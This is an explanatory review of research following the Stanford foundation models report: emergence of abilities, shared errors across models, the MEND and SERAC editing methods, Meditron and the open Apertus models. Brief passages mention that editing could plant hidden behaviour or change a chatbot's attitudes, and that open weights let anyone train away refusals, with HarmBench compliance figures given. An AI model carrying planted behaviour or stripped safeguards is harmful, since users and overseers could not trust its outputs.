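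The two definitions have caused confusion ever since. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow, while others call it emergent if nobody trained the model for it. The report uses the second definition, which an ability can meet even if it improves gradually.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden appearance of abilities might be a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score models. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but on a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in real models,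 where accuracy jumps sharply while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes one response, by Du and colleagues, who proposed measuring abilities against training loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size. They define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

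In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that changing how a task is scored does not always remove the jump. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training at each model size with hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size, as is usual, would see a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the successful group.

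The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of its last layer in 80 different ways and retraining each resulting copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this gap reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, so the gap is weaker evidence about reasoning.

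Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of emergence. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared once in the prompt, a very simple form of in-context learning. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but at different points in training. In the run that the researchers plotted, the probability of the right answer rose sharply within a short interval.

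When the jump occurred, parts of the network that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the previous number or on the one to be copied. The researchers then took a version of the model saved just before the jump and forced up to 16 of these parts to use the later attention patterns. This recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the lack of these patterns had been limiting the model.

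These experiments support a limited version of the report's claim. Some abilities arrive abruptly, and chance affects when. But the models were tiny by current standards, and larger models succeeded more consistently in both studies, so the uncertainty seems greatest for abilities that a model of a given size can only just learn. People can also discover an ability after training has finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and that experts still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

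### Whether different models share errors

The claim about homogenization was easier to test. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which Bommasani and Liang co-wrote, found that systems trained on the same data seemed more likely to fail the same people. This matters because competing companies often train their models on much the same public text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

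Inheritance from a common base explains only a small part of this agreement. On the second set, a shared base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and a shared developer with about 7. Otherwise comparable pairs with neither in common still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. The report predicted that errors would spread because everyone would build on the same few models, but even models from rival companies share many errors.

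Random guessing is a lenient standard, however, because some wrong answers tempt any reader. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took each pair among 38 models and used the other 36 to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They measured how similar two models were by how well a compression program could shrink the models' answers to 100 unrelated prompts when it processed them together. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance predicts and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Some excess agreement therefore remains, but it is much smaller than Kim and colleagues' figures suggest.

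Shared errors limit what users can gain by consulting several models. In the Colombian law test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that shortfall.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the hiring case, using real résumés. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would receive none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable, so the rejections may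 not all have been wrongful, unlike those in the example of the three employers.

A second simulation complicates the ethical argument. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, so a shared model could not reduce the number of people hired. Successful applicants did best when every firm used the same model, because favoured candidates could choose among many offers. Applicants who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. But Kim and colleagues measured how well applicants did only for those who found a job, which leaves out people rejected by every employer, the main concern of section 5.6.

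## Bosselut's later work on editable knowledge, medical models and open models

A fault in a widely shared model does less harm if somebody can correct it without changing the model's other behavior. Section 4.3 of the Stanford report, on adaptation, briefly discusses this problem, which it calls local model editing. In its example, a model badly mistranslates one phrase, and the owner wants to change the output only for that phrase and close variants. Bommasani and colleagues observe that existing methods varied in reliability and that the largest models were hard to edit at all.

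Bosselut is not credited on that section, but one of its five authors was Eric Mitchell, a Stanford graduate student with whom he published two editing methods by June 2022. The section cites the first, MEND, which came out in October 2021, so the citation in its present form must come from the revised report. Four of MEND's five authors (Mitchell, Bosselut, Chelsea Finn and Manning) had also worked on the report. Overlapping groups produced the passage and the method at about the same time, and possibly neither prompted the other.

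### Changing a fact in the weights

Developers can try to correct a fact by fine-tuning a model on a single example, but this tends to overfit. The model may give the new answer only when the question is worded exactly as in the example, or its answers to unrelated questions may change. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister. A good edit would produce "Boris Johnson" for both "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Who is the UK PM?" without changing the answer to a question about Lionel Messi's team.

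MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, which gives, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Much of a Transformer consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, u, by a matrix of weights, W. For one token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of such a layer has a simple form:

gradient of W = δuᵀ

Here δ lists how the error changes with each of the layer's outputs. Each entry in the gradient is one number from δ times one from u. If δ is (3, −1) and u is (2, 5), the rows of the gradient are (6, 15) and (−2, −5).

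This saves an enormous amount of computation. In a large model each list may have 10,000 numbers, so the matrix has 100 million. Even a very simple network that took in the whole matrix and produced an improved one would need about two trillion parameters. MEND's small editing networks take in only the two lists, 20,000 numbers in all, and return two altered lists, δ̃ and ũ. These give the new weights:

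W_new = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens in the example, and α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. The researchers edited only a few layers near the end of each model, or near the end of both the encoder and the decoder in models that have both.

The editing networks have to learn which changes work. In each round of training, they receive a question with a new answer and produce an edit. The researchers then test the edited model on a rewording of the question and on an unrelated question. The training minimizes

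0.1 × [−log P(new answer | reworded question)] + D

where D measures how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities on the unrelated question. Only the editing networks learn during this process. They begin by passing their input through unaltered, so their first edits are close to ordinary fine-tuning steps, which training then improves. In one test, removing this starting point cut the success rate from 86% to 27%. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor (GPU), even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

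On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, counting rewordings, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. MEND's edits also did about a quarter as much damage to the model's general ability to predict text. MEND's advantage was smaller on the largest model, an 11-billion-parameter T5, where it reached 89% and plain fine-tuning 87%, and neither measurably harmed other answers. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless describe MEND as the only method that could effectively edit models of more than 10 billion parameters, a claim their own 87% figure for fine-tuning hardly supports.

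MEND's advantage in speed is clearer, because it makes an edit in one step, while fine-tuning took up to 100. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) timed MEND at 98 seconds for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, while the rival method ROME needed more than 12 hours. But the timing doesn't show how many of those edits worked. MEND combines edits by adding up their weight changes, which can interfere with each other. On a small model with 139 million parameters, the success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 78% for 75 simultaneous edits and 67% for 125.

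A second weakness was that an edit could change the model's answers about related facts. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice-president, an office Mexico does not have. The researchers attributed this to the unrelated questions used in training, which were too easy to teach the editor which answers to leave unchanged. Their tests also did not cover what an edit implies, such as whether a model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister would deny that he is a private citizen, as it should.

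### Keeping corrections outside the model

The same five researchers tried a different approach the following year, after Bosselut had moved to EPFL. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe SERAC, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each correction as text in a separate memory. SERAC uses a form of the explicit storage discussed in the Modeling section, but only for corrections.

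SERAC adds two small networks to the original model. The first, a classifier, estimates the probability that each stored correction is relevant to a question. If the highest estimate is below 0.5, the original model answers the question. Otherwise SERAC passes the question and the best-matching correction to the second network, the counterfactual model, which answers as if the correction were true. The researchers train the two networks separately. The classifier learns from pairs of corrections and questions, some related and some not, and the counterfactual model learns to produce the right answer from a correction and a related question.

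They also wrote harder tests. One includes questions about what a correction implies, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", and near misses, which resemble the correction but should keep their old answers. In another, the correction is a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia, and the model must judge claims using that evidence. The results below are for ten corrections at once. "Side effects" are changed answers to questions that the corrections should not have affected.

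| Test | MEND: success | MEND: side effects | SERAC: success | SERAC: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 82% | 19% | 99% | 1% |
| Implications and near misses | 48% | 26% | 91% | 3% |
| Fact-checking | 60% | 2% | 88% | 5% |

Even a simple lookup table, which returned the stored answer whenever a question was similar enough, scored 94% on the rewordings, beating MEND. It scored only 52% on the harder questions, which often need an answer different from the stored one.

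With 75 corrections, SERAC worked almost as well as with one, while MEND's side effects outnumbered its successes. MEND's much better figure of 78% in the first paper came from a different test. In 2021 the researchers trained a separate editor for each number of edits. In 2022 they trained editors on one or ten edits and then gave them 75, which is closer to real use because a model's owner rarely knows in advance how many mistakes will need correcting.

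SERAC's errors came mostly from the classifier. In the fact-checking test it recognized only 71% of the near misses, partly because a sentence reporting 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States looks very much like one reporting 111,000. The counterfactual model was more reliable, and it was necessary at the time. When the researchers found the right correction in the same way but put it in the original model's prompt, success on the harder questions was 28%. GPT-4o's results with retrieval in Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that current models make much better use of such material, so a present-day version of SERAC might not need a second model to write its answers.

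The design has other limits that better models would not remove. SERAC uses one correction at a time, so it can't combine two, as the question about Sebastian I's government would require. Its matching rule also doesn't prefer newer corrections to older ones, so somebody has to delete outdated ones.

Mitchell and colleagues worried that the memory could grow without limit. Each correction takes only about 3 kilobytes, so a million would fit in 3 gigabytes, and choosing among them would probably be harder than storing them. They proposed training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the memory. This would put the corrections back into the weights, where nobody could read or delete them one by one.

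SERAC can also change a model's attitudes. When given an instruction to be positive about vaccines, a small chatbot changed its answer from "i think they're bad" to "they're great!", and the opposite instruction would presumably work as well. The MEND paper had already warned that a model's maintainers could use editing to plant hidden behaviour. This risk is close to the subject of the report's Misuse section, which Bosselut co-wrote.

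### Meditron and medical knowledge in the weights

Bosselut returned to medicine in November 2023, two years after the Stanford report's healthcare section proposed a central store of medical knowledge. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) continued training Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, on medical text. Bosselut is the last of the paper's 20 authors and one of its two contacts. The paper cites the Stanford report once, to support a remark about the size language models had reached, and doesn't present Meditron as a response to the healthcare section.

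The researchers trained two versions, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 48.1 billion tokens. Most of the text came from about 5 million medical papers and the abstracts of another 16 million. They also collected some 46,000 clinical guidelines from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. These made up a tiny part of the total, but they summarize the evidence in the form doctors use. The last 1% was general text of the kind Llama 2 had already been trained on, included to prevent the catastrophic forgetting described as a risk in the Modeling section. In trials with the smaller model, adding general text to the papers raised the average score from 54.6% to 56.2%. Adding abstracts and guidelines raised it further, to 58.9%, while adding a large amount of computer code lowered it to 49.0%.

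The test used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including two from medical examinations in the United States and India. One set, MedQA, had versions with four and five options. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Meditron averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.8% for Llama 2. More than half of this gain came from PubMedQA, which supplies the abstract needed to answer each question. The gain was only 0.2 points on medical questions from the general test MMLU, which come without such help. Training on billions of words of medical text seems to have improved the model's reading of research more than its recall of facts, perhaps because Llama 2 already contained much of the common knowledge.

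Fine-tuning on examination questions helped more, as did having the model reason through each question five times and take the most common answer. With both methods, Meditron scored 70.2% on the four-option MedQA, where people need about 60% to pass, and Llama 2 scored 63.8%. Hernández Cano and colleagues put Meditron within 5% of GPT-4. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores now matter mainly as evidence about training on specialist text.

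Meditron met only some of the healthcare section's requirements. Its training data includes medical papers only up to August 2023, and adding newer ones would take further training. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of whether a model supports its advice with evidence or admits uncertainty, which were both among the requirements. The researchers advised against medical use without further adaptation and testing, including randomized controlled trials in real practice. They released the weights and code, along with the guidelines whose publishers allowed it, so that others could do some of this adaptation and testing.

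### Access and Apertus

Meditron also illustrates a concern in section 1.3 of the Stanford report, that universities could adapt large models but depended on companies to make them. Bommasani and colleagues noted that industry had done almost all the work of building foundation models, with the Allen Institute for AI, where Bosselut had once worked, as a notable exception. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, and few researchers could afford to train a similar model. Smaller models were a poor substitute because some abilities had appeared only in large ones. Researchers could look for faults in the models that companies did release, but they would have to train their own to design better ones.

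The report predicted that the gap would stay large or grow, even with volunteer efforts such as EleutherAI and BigScience. It suggested that governments pay for shared computing, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Bosselut had made a related complaint about GPT-3 in the 2021 EPFL profile.

A publicly funded Swiss group later built two language models in much the way the report had suggested. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The group is centred on EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Bosselut is one of three leads, with Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. That is a more definite credit than a place in an author list, but the leads are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show how they divided the work.

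Few universities have the computing power to do the same. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in the world's top ten, with up to 4,096 GPUs running at once. The larger Meditron needed roughly 40,000 GPU-hours on older chips, based on the speed its team reported. The Apertus team estimate that repeating the training would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

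Many companies release a model's weights but not its training data, so users can't see what it learned from. The Apertus team released the weights, the training code, versions saved during training, the tests and the scripts that rebuild the data. An outside researcher who finds a fault can look for its source in the training data, or find the point in training when it appeared. These materials could also help researchers study emergence, although an ordinary university still couldn't repeat the full training run to test an explanation.

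The models learned from 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They outperform Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size at translating between German and the varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to copies of the web made years earlier. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

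To keep the models from reproducing their training text verbatim, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. It leaves selected tokens out of the training objective, so the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by adding book extracts to the training data up to 128 times each. When prompted with the start of an extract, the models produced continuations that were on average no closer to the original than to an unrelated book. But they reproduced 22 of the 10,672 extracts largely intact, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, which shift the gaps, so a model can learn from one copy the words skipped in another.

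Openness makes some kinds of misuse harder to prevent, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals. The Apertus team therefore relied on filtering the data beforehand and did not try to make the models resist users trying to get around their safeguards. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied 32% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3 and 11% for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of similar size. All three have open weights, so openness alone does not explain the result. The team also recognized that a model fluent in rarely served languages could help people spread propaganda in them, a new form of the disinformation problem that Bosselut had written about in 2021. They tested for this by hand, along with questions about weapons and false medical claims, and found room for improvement but nothing they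 thought should delay the release.
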